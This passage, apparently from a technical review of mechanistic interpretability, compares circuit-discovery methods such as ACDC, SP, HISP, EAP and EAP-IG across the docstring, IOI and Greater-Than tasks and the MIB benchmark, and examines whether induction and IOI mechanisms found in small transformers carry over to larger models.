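ACDC came first in most of the docstring comparisons above. The most direct evidence on whether that ranking holds for larger models is from Conmy and colleagues, who ran ACDC, SP and HISP on the docstring, IOI and Greater-Than tasks. The last two tasks use GPT-2 small, whose graph has 24 times as many edges as the docstring model's. In their standard setting, the methods rank in the same order on all three tasks, but in most of the other settings they tried, the order differs between tasks.

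### Three methods on three tasks

The table gives the AUCs for edges. "Task metric" means the search optimised the task's own measure instead of KL divergence. This measure is the logit difference for docstring and IOI, and the extra probability on later years for Greater-Than.

| Replacement and measure | Task | ACDC | SP | HISP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted activations, KL divergence | Docstring | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
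| | Greater-Than | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| | IOI | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Corrupted activations, task metric | Docstring | 0.972 | 0.942 | 0.821 |
| | Greater-Than | 0.461 | 0.812 | 0.706 |
| | IOI | 0.589 | 0.707 | 0.836 |
| Zeros, KL divergence | Docstring | 0.906 | 0.428 | 0.805 |
| | Greater-Than | 0.701 | 0.163 | 0.693 |
| | IOI | 0.539 | 0.486 | 0.792 |
| Zeros, task metric | Docstring | 0.929 | 0.482 | 0.821 |
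| | Greater-Than | 0.491 | 0.639 | 0.706 |
| | IOI | 0.447 | 0.393 | 0.836 |

ACDC wins in all four settings on docstring, but in only three of the eight GPT-2 comparisons. With the task metric and corrupted activations, it ranks first on docstring but last on both GPT-2 tasks. With KL divergence and activations replaced by zeros, it leads HISP by 0.10 on docstring and trails it by 0.25 on IOI. Whether ACDC wins on GPT-2 depends on both the metric and the replacement values, which the docstring results alone don't show.

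HISP's wins with zeros are less certain than they look. Its formula for zeros differs from its formula for corrupted activations, yet the two sets of scores match to three decimals, except on IOI with KL divergence. The table may repeat the same runs. ACDC's fall on IOI, from 0.869 to 0.539, doesn't depend on HISP's scores.

The docstring ranking is a better guide to which method finds the right nodes. With corrupted activations, the three methods rank in the same order on all three tasks for a given metric. With KL divergence, that order is ACDC, SP, HISP, and with the task metric it is SP, ACDC, HISP. SP's lead over ACDC with the task metric is small on docstring (0.941 against 0.938), but it also appears on Greater-Than (0.811 against 0.766) and IOI (0.797 against 0.777). With zeros instead of corrupted activations, the order differs between tasks.

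Conmy and colleagues also write that ACDC works better on docstring with the task metric than with KL divergence. Their table supports this only when activations are replaced with zeros, and shows the reverse when they are replaced with corrupted activations. The difference on docstring is at most 0.023 in both cases. On GPT-2 small, with corrupted activations, switching from KL divergence to the task metric lowers ACDC's score by 0.280 on IOI and 0.392 on Greater-Than.

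### Why the task metric fails on GPT-2 small

Differences between the answer keys probably explain part of the fall on IOI. The IOI key includes "negative name mover" heads, which reduce the logit of the correct name. Keeping them doesn't help a search that maximises the logit difference, and ACDC didn't find them at any threshold when it used this metric. The docstring key leaves out harmful heads such as 2.2, so a method that misses them doesn't score lower on that task.

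A search can also find a circuit whose logit difference exceeds the full model's. Conmy and colleagues found IOI circuits with logit differences above 15, compared with 4.11 for the full model. The 98-edge docstring circuit, found with the same kind of objective, scored slightly below its full model. The docstring results therefore gave little indication of a problem that is severe on IOI.

A method can have an AUC below 0.5 without preferring wrong edges, because the ROC curves connect their points with steps. Suppose a search finds 40% of the key with almost no errors, and the next circuit on its curve is the whole model. The curve stays at 0.4 until the false-positive rate reaches 1, so the AUC is about 0.4, and the method would look worse than chance even though its one small circuit was accurate.

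Something like this may have happened on Greater-Than. The ACDC paper's abstract reports a circuit of 68 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. That run used the task metric, and ACDC's AUC in that setting is 0.461. The circuit has perfect precision against the 262-edge key and contains about 26% of the key's edges. This might be a very good result for a researcher looking for the core of a mechanism.

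### The same AUC can mean a much worse circuit

AUCs from different tasks are also hard to compare because the keys take up different shares of their graphs. If the key contains a share $\pi$ of all edges, and a method finds a share $r$ of the key with a false-positive rate of $f$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

The table applies this to a method that finds the whole key ($r = 1$).

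| Task | Edges in key | Other edges | Wrong edges at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision at 1% | Precision at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docstring | 37 | 1,340 | 13 | 74% | 36% |
| IOI | 1,041 | 31,882 | 319 | 77% | 40% |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 32,661 | 327 | 44% | 14% |

Even if the ROC curves were identical, most of the edges in the Greater-Than circuit would be wrong. To match the precision of the docstring circuit, the method would need a false-positive rate of about 0.28% on Greater-Than.

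The difference in precision comes from the size of the reference circuit, which partly depends on which connections its makers chose to include. Precision on Greater-Than would be higher if the reference circuit included the early-layer connections that Conmy and colleagues left out. Model size doesn't explain the difference, because IOI uses the same graph as Greater-Than and scores slightly better than docstring.

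The gap between 0.982 on docstring and 0.869 on IOI also understates the difference in accuracy. At those AUCs, by the time ACDC includes a given edge of the docstring key, it has included on average about 24 wrong edges, which is fewer than the number of edges in the key. The average is about 4,200 for IOI, or four times the size of the key, and about 4,800 for Greater-Than, or 18 times the size of the key. The stepped curves make all three numbers somewhat too high, but the circuits with which ACDC wins on GPT-2 small are clearly much less accurate than those it finds on docstring.

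### What ACDC costs as the graph grows

ACDC needs about one run of the model for every edge. In an attention-only model with $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the number of edges into heads is

$$3HL + \tfrac{3}{2} H^2 L (L-1)$$

This gives 1,248 edges for the docstring model and about 1.5 million for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, before counting any MLPs. Each run also takes longer in a bigger model, so the total running time grows faster than the number of edges.

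Syed and colleagues tested exact activation patching of every edge on docstring but left it out for IOI and Greater-Than because it took too much compute on GPT-2 small. At one run per edge, the number of runs grows roughly with the square of the number of nodes, though they describe the growth as exponential.

Much of the computation goes into scoring the method rather than using it. Most of the points on Conmy and colleagues' ROC curves came from slow runs that returned large circuits, which they don't expect to be very important in practice. Finding a single small circuit takes much less computation. In 2026, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* reported 75 runs of ACDC on models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters.

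Gradient-based methods avoid the problem because they don't need a separate run for each edge. EAP-IG has two variants. One usually takes five interpolation steps in total, and the other usually takes five per layer. On the docstring model, the choice hardly affects how long a researcher waits, but on a model with 32 layers, the second variant needs about 160 steps and the first needs five.

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present a library with thirteen discovery algorithms, including ACDC, and recommend EAP-IG as the default. They say ACDC takes substantially more compute than the EAP family. Current practice on larger models has therefore moved away from ACDC, the method that won on the docstring circuit, at least partly for reasons other than accuracy.

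### How MIB compares methods on larger models

Larger models have no reliable reference circuits, so researchers judge methods by how well the circuits they find reproduce the model's behaviour. MIB, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, does this for GPT-2 small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. Its tasks are IOI, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and school science questions from the ARC dataset. It doesn't include docstring or induction.

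For each task, MIB considers only models with at least 75% accuracy. The docstring model, with 56% accuracy on its main prompts, would not have qualified. GPT-2 small qualifies only for IOI, so IOI is the only task on which MIB covers the full range of model sizes.

For each method, the benchmark builds circuits of increasing size, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them. It measures the logit difference $m$ between the right answer and the answer that would be right for a counterpart prompt. Faithfulness is the share of the full model's value that a circuit $C_k$ with a share $k$ of the edges recovers, starting from an empty circuit:

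$$f(C_k) = \frac{m(C_k) - m(\emptyset)}{m(\text{model}) - m(\emptyset)}$$

Two scores summarise the resulting curve:

$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\, dk \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(C_k)|\, dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) measures how well a circuit does the task. Higher is better, and values can exceed 1. The circuit-model distance (CMD) measures how far a circuit's behavior is from the model's, so zero is best.

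Random circuits get a CMD of about 0.75. A method would get exactly 0.75 if its circuits recovered nothing with half of the model's edges and everything with all of them, because the benchmark interpolates linearly between those two sizes. Choosing edges at random is therefore almost useless, even when the circuit keeps half of the model's edges.

Both integrals give equal weight to equal ranges of size, so circuits with less than 1% of the edges make up only 1% of the range. A method that failed completely below 1% and was perfect above it would have a CMD of about 0.01, as good as the best published results. CMD therefore gives little weight to circuits as small as the ones people have found by hand, such as the Greater-Than key, which contains 0.8% of GPT-2 small's edges, and the docstring key, which contains 2.7% of its model's.

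### Exact patching wins on GPT-2 small and loses on Qwen

The main results of Mueller and colleagues don't include ACDC, SP or HISP, but they do include close relatives of each:

- *Exact edge patching* measures the effect of every edge by running the model, as ACDC does, but tests each edge separately without keeping earlier removals in place.
- *Uniform gradient sampling* (UGS) learns which edges to keep, much as SP learns which nodes to keep.
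- *Node attribution patching* estimates the effects of nodes from gradients. HISP uses the same formula apart from taking absolute values.

The table's first column gives edge AUCs on another model, which Mueller and colleagues trained to carry out IOI with a known circuit. The other columns give CMD on IOI. Unless marked otherwise, the methods that replace activations took the replacements from counterpart prompts. The last method, information flow routes, keeps an edge if the signal that one component writes is similar to what the next one reads, and doesn't replace activations.

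| Method | Known circuit (AUC, higher is better) | GPT-2 small | Qwen 0.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact edge patching | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| UGS | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 | – | – |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| EAP, mean activations | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| EAP, optimal ablation | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 | – | – |
| EAP-IG, inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
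| EAP-IG, activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Node attribution patching | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Random | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

Exact edge patching has the best score on GPT-2 small, but on Qwen, which is only about four times larger, it does worse than node attribution patching. Mueller and colleagues suggest that this may be because they used few prompts, since the method was too slow to run on more. They also note that the effect of removing many edges together can't be predicted from testing them one at a time. ACDC is less affected by this second problem because it keeps earlier removals in place, so the result doesn't show that ACDC would fail on Qwen too.

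Node attribution patching does badly throughout, as HISP did in Conmy and colleagues' standard setting. This is partly because MIB's measure of circuit size counts each node as all of its outgoing edges, so a circuit made of nodes can't be as sparse as one made of edges. HISP had a similar disadvantage on docstrings.

The gradient-based edge methods also do well on larger models. EAP, which did well against the hand-found keys, scores 0.01 on IOI in Llama, the same as both versions of EAP-IG. Of the methods MIB tested, EAP-IG with interpolated inputs does best on average across all tasks and both scores.

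Earlier benchmarks gave little reason to prefer EAP-IG to plain EAP. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* left EAP-IG out of its docstring, IOI and Greater-Than comparison on the grounds that the two performed about equally well there. On IOI, they have the same CMD in GPT-2 small, but in Qwen plain EAP scores 0.15 and EAP-IG 0.02 (lower is better). Model size doesn't fully explain this difference, because the gap closes in Llama, which is larger than Qwen. On the harder ARC questions, plain EAP has the best score in Llama, 0.18.

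### Newer methods, and where they stop working

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB to compare new methods. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits.

One team combined existing methods in three ways. The simplest averages the edge scores from EAP and the two forms of EAP-IG, the second uses EAP-IG's scores as the starting point for Edge Pruning, and the third, a hybrid, averages all four sets of scores. The hybrid reached the highest CPR on IOI in GPT-2 small, 2.43, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with interpolated inputs. The published scores for these combinations don't include any model larger than Qwen.

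A second team kept the EAP-IG scores but changed how the circuit is selected. They recalculated the scores on many resamples of the training prompts and dropped edges whose effect changed sign between resamples. They also reserved a fixed share of the circuit for edges that help, and replaced the usual greedy selection with an optimisation over the whole circuit. Their CMD on IOI is between 0.01 and 0.04 on all four models. On multiple-choice questions in Llama, it is 0.45, compared with 0.09 for plain EAP.

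The third team scored whole paths from the input to the output instead of single edges. On IOI, this gave a CMD of 0.02 in GPT-2 small, as good as any method in the table, but 0.57 in Qwen, not far from the 0.72 of random circuits. Exact patching also did as well as any method on GPT-2 small and failed on the next larger model.

A method that does poorly on a small model can also do well on a larger one. Node attribution patching with integrated gradients has a CPR of only 0.76 on IOI in GPT-2 small, but 1.87 on multiple-choice questions in Llama, the best score for that task and model. A researcher choosing a method based on GPT-2 small would have rejected it.

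*Circuit Fingerprints* (Saurez, Sengar and Har, 2026) proposes a method that needs neither gradients nor interventions. It runs the possible answers through the model by themselves, takes the difference between their internal vectors, and looks for components that write in that direction. The paper reports that the method performs comparably to gradient-based methods on CPR and CMD, in tests on models from four families with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The library by Seth and colleagues (2026) sorts its thirteen algorithms by how widely they have been tested. It labels seven of them "research" rather than "stable" because they have been validated only on IOI in GPT-2 small, so its developers evidently don't regard success on one small model as enough.

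### Do circuits known by construction predict better?

A reference circuit found by hand may be wrong, so errors in these circuits could explain a disagreement between the docstring and IOI rankings. Models whose circuits are known by construction avoid this problem. But the rankings on the tracr models in the ACDC study conflicted across types of ablation, because the reference circuits suited only zero ablation. With zero ablation, ACDC ranked first, SP second and HISP third. With corrupted activations, ACDC tied with HISP on one program and fell far behind it on the other.

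*InterpBench* (2024) offers a larger and more realistic collection of 86 small transformers trained to implement known circuits, most of them generated by tracr. ACDC found the true circuits substantially better than SP did, whether SP worked on nodes or on edges, which agrees with the docstring ranking. The difference between ACDC and EAP-IG wasn't statistically significant, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' docstring experiment ACDC needed far fewer edges than EAP-IG.

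The MIB scores above allow a rough test of how well the ranking of methods on one model predicts their ranking on another. Seven methods have scores on all five models. The table below gives the Spearman correlation between their IOI rankings on different models, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Ranking on | GPT-2 small | Qwen 0.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
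| Known-circuit model | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| GPT-2 small | – | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

The ranking of methods on GPT-2 small predicts the rankings on the larger models much better than the ranking on the known-circuit model does, but two things inflate this advantage. First, the rankings on GPT-2 small and the larger models use the same score, while the known-circuit model's ranking uses AUCs. Second, the seven methods compared are those that needed little enough compute to run on Llama, and most are variants of attribution patching. Adding the three methods that ran only on the smaller models lowers the correlation between the GPT-2 small and Qwen rankings from 0.93 to 0.47, almost entirely because of exact edge patching.

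The high correlations mostly reflect a gap between good and bad methods. EAP and both forms of EAP-IG are tied on GPT-2 small, so results on that model don't help in choosing among them.

Small differences in the known-circuit column probably mean little. Random scores should give an AUC of 0.5 on average, but the three random runs averaged 0.44. That deviation is almost as large as the gap between EAP with mean activations (0.78) and EAP-IG with interpolated inputs (0.71). These two methods rank in the opposite order on every real model.

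No method in that column exceeds 0.81, although ACDC, SP and others have scored well above 0.9 on docstring. The known-circuit model may be harder, or the docstring key may inflate the scores of methods based on patching, because people used patching to find it. Running ACDC on the known-circuit model would help separate these explanations. None of the methods submitted to the 2025 competition has a published score on that model either, so the newest results don't show whether those methods find true circuits.

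### A different answer on every run

Even if someone could produce a reference circuit for a larger model, scoring edges against that single circuit may make less sense there. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* ran ACDC on a copying task similar to induction, in which the model sees A B C D and later has to continue A B C with D. Three runs on inputs with tokens from the same frequency band gave circuits with different edges, but the circuits worked equally well on one another's inputs. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges that appeared in the circuits for most frequency bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

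If one of those circuits were treated as the ground truth, the others would score lower for edges that work just as well, and ACDC's AUC would partly depend on chance. The paper suggests running a method several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which would also make comparisons between methods fairer. These repeated runs would be quick on the docstring model.

In the same experiments, apparent accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when the test kept every outgoing edge of each selected component instead of only the selected edges. A method may therefore seem to win on a larger model because the test included thousands of edges that the method hadn't selected.

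### Should a method have to pass on small models first?

*InterpBench* argues that success on small models is a minimum requirement, because a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model with a single known algorithm won't give faithful results on a state-of-the-art one. Some of the evidence fits this claim. With zeros and KL divergence, SP scored 0.428 on docstring, and it also scored below 0.5 on both GPT-2 tasks. But success on a small model doesn't guarantee success on larger ones. Information flow routes did about as well as EAP-IG on the known-circuit model but came last on IOI in all four real models.

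Exact edge patching had an AUC of 0.28 on the known circuit, worse than random scores, but the best CMD on IOI in GPT-2 small. A strict entry requirement would have excluded it. This doesn't quite refute the argument for such a requirement, because a circuit can reproduce behaviour without containing the true edges, and the method was tested on few prompts. But a failure on a small model, like ACDC's on the tracr programs, is a reason to check the settings before discarding the method.

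A more serious objection is that attention-only models lack components, such as MLPs, that a method has to handle in larger models. Contextual decomposition did very well at finding heads in the docstring, IOI and Greater-Than circuits, but the published comparison did not test it on selecting MLPs. The version in Seth and colleagues' library relies on approximations for gated MLPs and rotary position embeddings, two features of many newer models. Its docstring score can't show how much those approximations reduce accuracy, because the docstring model has neither feature.

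Small models are still worth using first, mainly because finding mistakes such as EAP's inaccurate edge estimates takes little compute there. But a good docstring score is only weak evidence that a method will beat its competitors elsewhere. Before relying on one, a researcher could repeat the comparison on IOI in GPT-2 small with a different metric and different replacement values, since ACDC kept its lead under those changes on docstring but lost it on IOI. Exact edge patching and path scoring would have passed even that test, so the researcher should also test at least one model from a newer family.

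## Do larger models use the same mechanisms?

Results on a small model are a better guide to larger models if they all solve the task the same way. For induction, there is fairly good evidence that small and larger models share at least part of the mechanism. There is much less evidence of this for docstrings, and on the IOI task, different models appear to use different mechanisms.

### Induction from two layers to forty

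Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers. The smallest had one to six layers, with or without MLPs, and the largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They asked whether induction heads account for most in-context learning, which they define as the improvement in a model's predictions as it sees more of a text. They measured this improvement as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th.

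"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" identifies induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens, because weights are much harder to analyse in models with MLPs. A head in a large model can therefore count as an induction head without using the same mechanism as the heads in the two-layer model.

In models with more than one layer, induction heads formed abruptly early in training. During the same period, the measure of in-context learning rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms). One-layer models showed neither change. To test the connection, the researchers altered the architecture so that each head could mix the previous position's key into the current one:

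$$k_j' = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is learned and $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. The key at each position then contains information about the previous token, without needing an earlier layer to supply it. With this change, one-layer models also learned to use context, and deeper models learned to do so earlier in training.

Olsson and colleagues consider ablation their best evidence, but they ablated heads only in small models. In the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning. Removing induction heads from small models with MLPs also reduced in-context learning, but Olsson and colleagues regard this as only suggestive evidence that the heads account for most of it.

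For the full-scale models, the evidence is correlational. Induction heads and in-context learning appear at about the same time, but each model has only about 15 training snapshots, so the match in timing is less precise. Other mechanisms that need two layers might also form during this period.

Induction heads in different models may be connected to earlier heads differently. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second circuit in GPT-2, in which an earlier head attends to previous copies of the current token and copies their *position*, and the induction head then attends one position later. The earlier head feeds the induction head's query, whereas in the standard circuit an earlier head feeds its key. A method that correctly found the second circuit would score lower if graded against the standard one.

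The standard route also seems to exist in GPT-2 small. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang (2026) computed Elhage and colleagues' composition score for every pair of heads in seven models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, the previous-token head 4.11 had the highest key-composition score with each of the five induction heads. Value composition, which is rare in small attention-only models, scored below chance for at least half the pairs of heads in each of the seven models.

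Wang also found that removing two directions from the residual stream reduced copying by 82% to 96% in six models. This is weak evidence for a shared mechanism because the removal damaged much more than copying. In the three models from Pythia, a family of openly available language models, the loss on ordinary text rose by more than eight nats. For comparison, guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of about 10.8 nats.

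Researchers have since ablated induction heads in larger models too. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, gave four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters a list of 500 random words, followed by a repeat of one word from the middle. They measured the probability of the word that had come next in the list, averaged over 5,000 shuffled lists. For the versions trained to follow instructions, the results were:

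| Model | One induction head removed | 100 induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 4.3% | 1.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.42% | 0.02% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.35% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07% | 0.06% |

Removing 100 random heads usually raised the probability, so having fewer heads doesn't by itself explain the falls in the first three models. Llama showed little induction on this test even with all its heads. A single repeated word is a weak cue, so this result doesn't rule out induction in Llama on longer repeats.

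How the researchers chose the heads is a bigger concern. The average head in these models had an induction score between 0.26 and 0.54, while *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives about 0.011 as the chance level for a random head in its own test. If most heads score highly, the score may not be good at picking out induction heads.

### Learning from examples

The hypothesis that induction heads account for most in-context learning has held up less well. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) tested it on few-shot tasks, where the prompt gives several worked examples and then a new input. The paper compared induction heads with function vector (FV) heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task.

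The study looked for FV heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. It shuffled the answers in a prompt's examples so that the examples no longer taught the task. It then replaced one head's output with its average over correct prompts and measured how much this helped the model give the right answer.

The top 2% of heads on each score did not overlap in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the others. But the scores were correlated, with FV heads typically ranking around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Ablating induction heads could therefore hurt performance partly because some of them also act as FV heads. To control for this, Yin and Steinhardt kept the top 2% of FV heads intact when they ablated induction heads, and vice versa.

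They measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the top function vector (FV) heads reduced accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing FV heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced accuracy substantially. The two kinds of head had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the difference between them grew with model size.

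The result was different for the measure that Olsson and colleagues used, the difference between early and late loss. In models with over 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing FV heads did, though the gap narrowed as the models grew. Few-shot accuracy and improvement over a long text are both called in-context learning, but they depend on different heads.

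Induction may still help models develop the FV mechanism, as Yin and Steinhardt suggest. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and FV heads at around step 16,000. Many FV heads started out with high induction scores, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction, but they didn't test whether a model could develop FV heads without induction.

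How much a model relies on induction heads also depends on its training. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three 36-layer models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One was an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model. Another started with four layers and grew by copying blocks of layers during training. The third ran one block of eight layers twice in each pass, so it had 28 distinct layers.

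Removing the heads with the highest induction scores reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. It also raised the loss on later tokens more. FV heads remained important, so this qualifies Yin and Steinhardt's conclusion without overturning it. The result also shows that size and training data don't fully determine which mechanism a model relies on.

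The two-layer circuit is therefore a reasonable stand-in for literal copying in larger models, but a poor one for few-shot learning, because the heads that matter most for few-shot learning in large models perform a function that the two-layer circuit lacks.

### Docstrings and variables

The docstring circuit shares its last step with the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The argument movers, heads 3.0 and 3.6, copy a name into the prediction much as IOI's name mover heads do. But the circuits choose the name differently, since the IOI circuit relies on suppressing the repeated name. So if a method finds the copying heads in one model, that is only weak evidence that it can find the heads that guide the choice in the other.

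In the three-layer model that can do the docstring task, the MLPs may compute part of the answer, or they may only give the model more capacity to learn the same attention circuit. No one has published an analysis of that model that would show which is true.

No one appears to have hand-traced a docstring circuit in a larger code model either. The Llama and Gemma circuits in *Circuit Condensation* come from retrained models, so they may not match the mechanisms in the original models.

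The closest parallel is in a model trained with most of its weights set to zero. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* examines how this model retrieves the type of a Python variable called `current`, which is either a set or a string. A head in layer 4 copies the variable's name into the position of the value that follows it, `set()` or `""`. When the type matters later, a head in layer 6 uses the name to find that position and copies the type from there.

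The docstring circuit similarly stores a name at a nearby position so that a later head can search for it. But the researchers say only that they believe the model works this way, and training with such sparse weights may favour simple circuits like these.

*How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?* (2025) traces a related behaviour in a transformer trained on artificial programs, where one variable can refer to another. Patching showed that head 6.5 was crucial for following the first reference, and head 7.7 was too, to a lesser extent. This supports the idea that attention heads can track variables, but it doesn't show that large code models do so with similar circuits.

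### One task, several circuits

In Adhikari's counterexample, a small model does the same kind of task as GPT-2 small using a much shorter circuit. The model has one layer with two attention heads and no MLPs. Each prompt reduces an IOI sentence to two names, a repeat of one of them, and a marker. The model must then give the name that occurred only once.

With a single head, the model gives each name a probability of about 50%. With two heads, it always gets the right answer. The first head attends about equally to the two original names, and its output mostly supports both. The second head attends to the repeated name and to the one that occurs only once, and its output mostly supports the right name over the wrong one. If $c$ and $w$ are the directions for the correct and wrong names, the ideal version of the sum is

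$$(c + w) + (c - w) = 2c$$

The wrong name cancels out, though only approximately in the trained heads, because the second head also contributes somewhat to the sum of the two names. GPT-2 small passes information through several groups of heads in successive layers. Adhikari suggests that its circuit may be more complicated than the task requires because the model also has to perform many other tasks.

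The prompts may also explain why the two-head solution is so simple. There are only six names and 60 possible sequences, and every training batch contained all 60, so perfect accuracy doesn't show that the model can handle new cases. The names always occupy the same positions, and accuracy fell to about 70% without positional embeddings. GPT-2 small has to recognise the pattern in sentences of different lengths and wordings, which the two-head solution might not be able to do.

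Even a small increase in depth changes the mechanism. Adhikari also trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, and removed the first layer's output from the second layer's query, key and value inputs, one at a time. Accuracy fell by about 100% for the query, 93% for the value and 27% for the key. Adhikari described the composition as query-value in the paper's original abstract, but as primarily query-key in the version published in July 2026. The ablation figures fit the earlier description better.

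The docstring and induction models learned from ordinary text or code, so this objection applies to them less directly. But larger models trained on text can also differ from one another. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, studied IOI in three models that use about a billion parameters per token. One of them, OLMoE, sends each token through a selection of MLP blocks called experts. Xu selected heads by their attention patterns, replaced their outputs with averages and recorded the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

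| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token heads | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction heads | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Heads that attend to the right name | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| Heads that attend to the repeated name | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| *Accuracy of the intact model* | *90.4%* | *87.8%* | *58.6%* |

The same type of head can be essential in one model and unhelpful in another. However, attention patterns are an imperfect way to select heads. If the selection missed important heads in one model, that model would seem to use a different mechanism even if it didn't. Removing random heads from the same layers also sometimes changed accuracy by ten points or more.

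Xu found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name on only 57% of prompts, barely above chance, whereas it rarely made errors on Zhang and colleagues' IOI prompts. Xu's prompts or code may differ from theirs in some important way, so the comparison between the larger models needs replication.

### MLPs

In larger models, MLPs may matter even for copying. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* zeroed the output of the head with the highest induction score, then zeroed the output of the MLP in the same layer. Removing the MLP had a comparable or larger effect. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, for example, removing the MLP changed the copying score by 2.16, while removing the head changed it by 1.41.

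This comparison probably exaggerates the MLP's role in induction, because an entire MLP block does much more than a single head, and zeroing its output disrupts everything that depends on it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that induction in larger models depends on attention alone.

A method that searches only among heads could credit a head with work done by an MLP that reads the head's output. Testing the method on the docstring and induction circuits wouldn't expose this error, because the small models have no MLPs. For the same reason, it wouldn't test how well the method estimates the change in a signal as it passes through an MLP's non-linear function. This matters especially for methods that use gradients or split activations into parts instead of running the model with each component removed.

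### Heads that make up for one another

The induction model has some redundancy, in heads 1.5 and 1.6, but larger models can spread the same work across many more heads.

Wang measured copying in GPT-2 small by how much the model's predictions improve when 128 random tokens are repeated exactly. Replacing the outputs of the five known induction heads with averages removed 60.8% of that improvement. Replacing the outputs of a group of 30 heads that includes these five removed 94.7%. Random groups with the same number of heads from each layer removed a median of 1.9%.

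The 39% that remains after the five heads are removed must come from routes that bypass them. This experiment doesn't show whether those routes also contribute in the intact model or become active only when the five heads are missing. Testing heads one at a time in the intact model would miss any that act only as substitutes. *Conditional Co-Ablation* aims to find them.

Removing heads together can also do more damage than removing them separately would suggest. In Pythia 1B, removing the heads that attend to the right name raised IOI accuracy by 7 points, and removing those that attend to the repeated name lowered it by 33. Xu found that removing both groups lowered accuracy by 53 points, rather than the 26 expected if the effects added up, and the model then scored the wrong name higher on average. A method that adds up individual effects would underestimate the importance of these heads,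 and could discard the first group as harmful.

Growing a model during training by copying its layers may make such redundancy more common. Kapl and colleagues found that most strong induction heads in their grown model descended from heads that already showed induction early in training, and that similar patterns repeated across the layers.

### More heads with more jobs

The four-layer model has 32 heads, and at least one, head 1.4, has several functions. Pythia 6.9B has 1,024 heads, too many for a person to study each one as closely as head 1.4. Researchers therefore often select heads by a score. Yin and Steinhardt, for example, used the top 2%, which is about 20 heads in Pythia 6.9B. In the two-layer induction model, 2% would be less than one head, so that model can't be used to test whether such a cutoff wrongly includes some heads.

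A head that fits one label, such as "induction head", may also do other things. In their largest model, Olsson and colleagues found induction heads that also helped translate between English, French and German, or matched abstract patterns. One of them matched lines such as "blue pear" and "July bird" by category, putting about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right type. Xu found heads in OLMo and OLMoE that belonged to the induction group and also attended to the right name in IOI prompts.

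This makes it easy to identify the right head but give the wrong reason for its importance. Yin and Steinhardt's initial ablations seemed to show that induction heads mattered for few-shot learning, but most of the effect disappeared when they ablated only induction heads that didn't also score highly as FV heads. Scoring a method against the docstring answer key can't reveal this kind of error, because the score depends only on which heads and edges the method selects, not on the explanation of what they do.

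In a looped model, the same head runs more than once in each forward pass and can receive different inputs each time. A graph with one node per head would merge these uses, even if only one of them mattered for the task. The two small models cannot be used to test whether a method separates these uses, because each of their heads runs only once.
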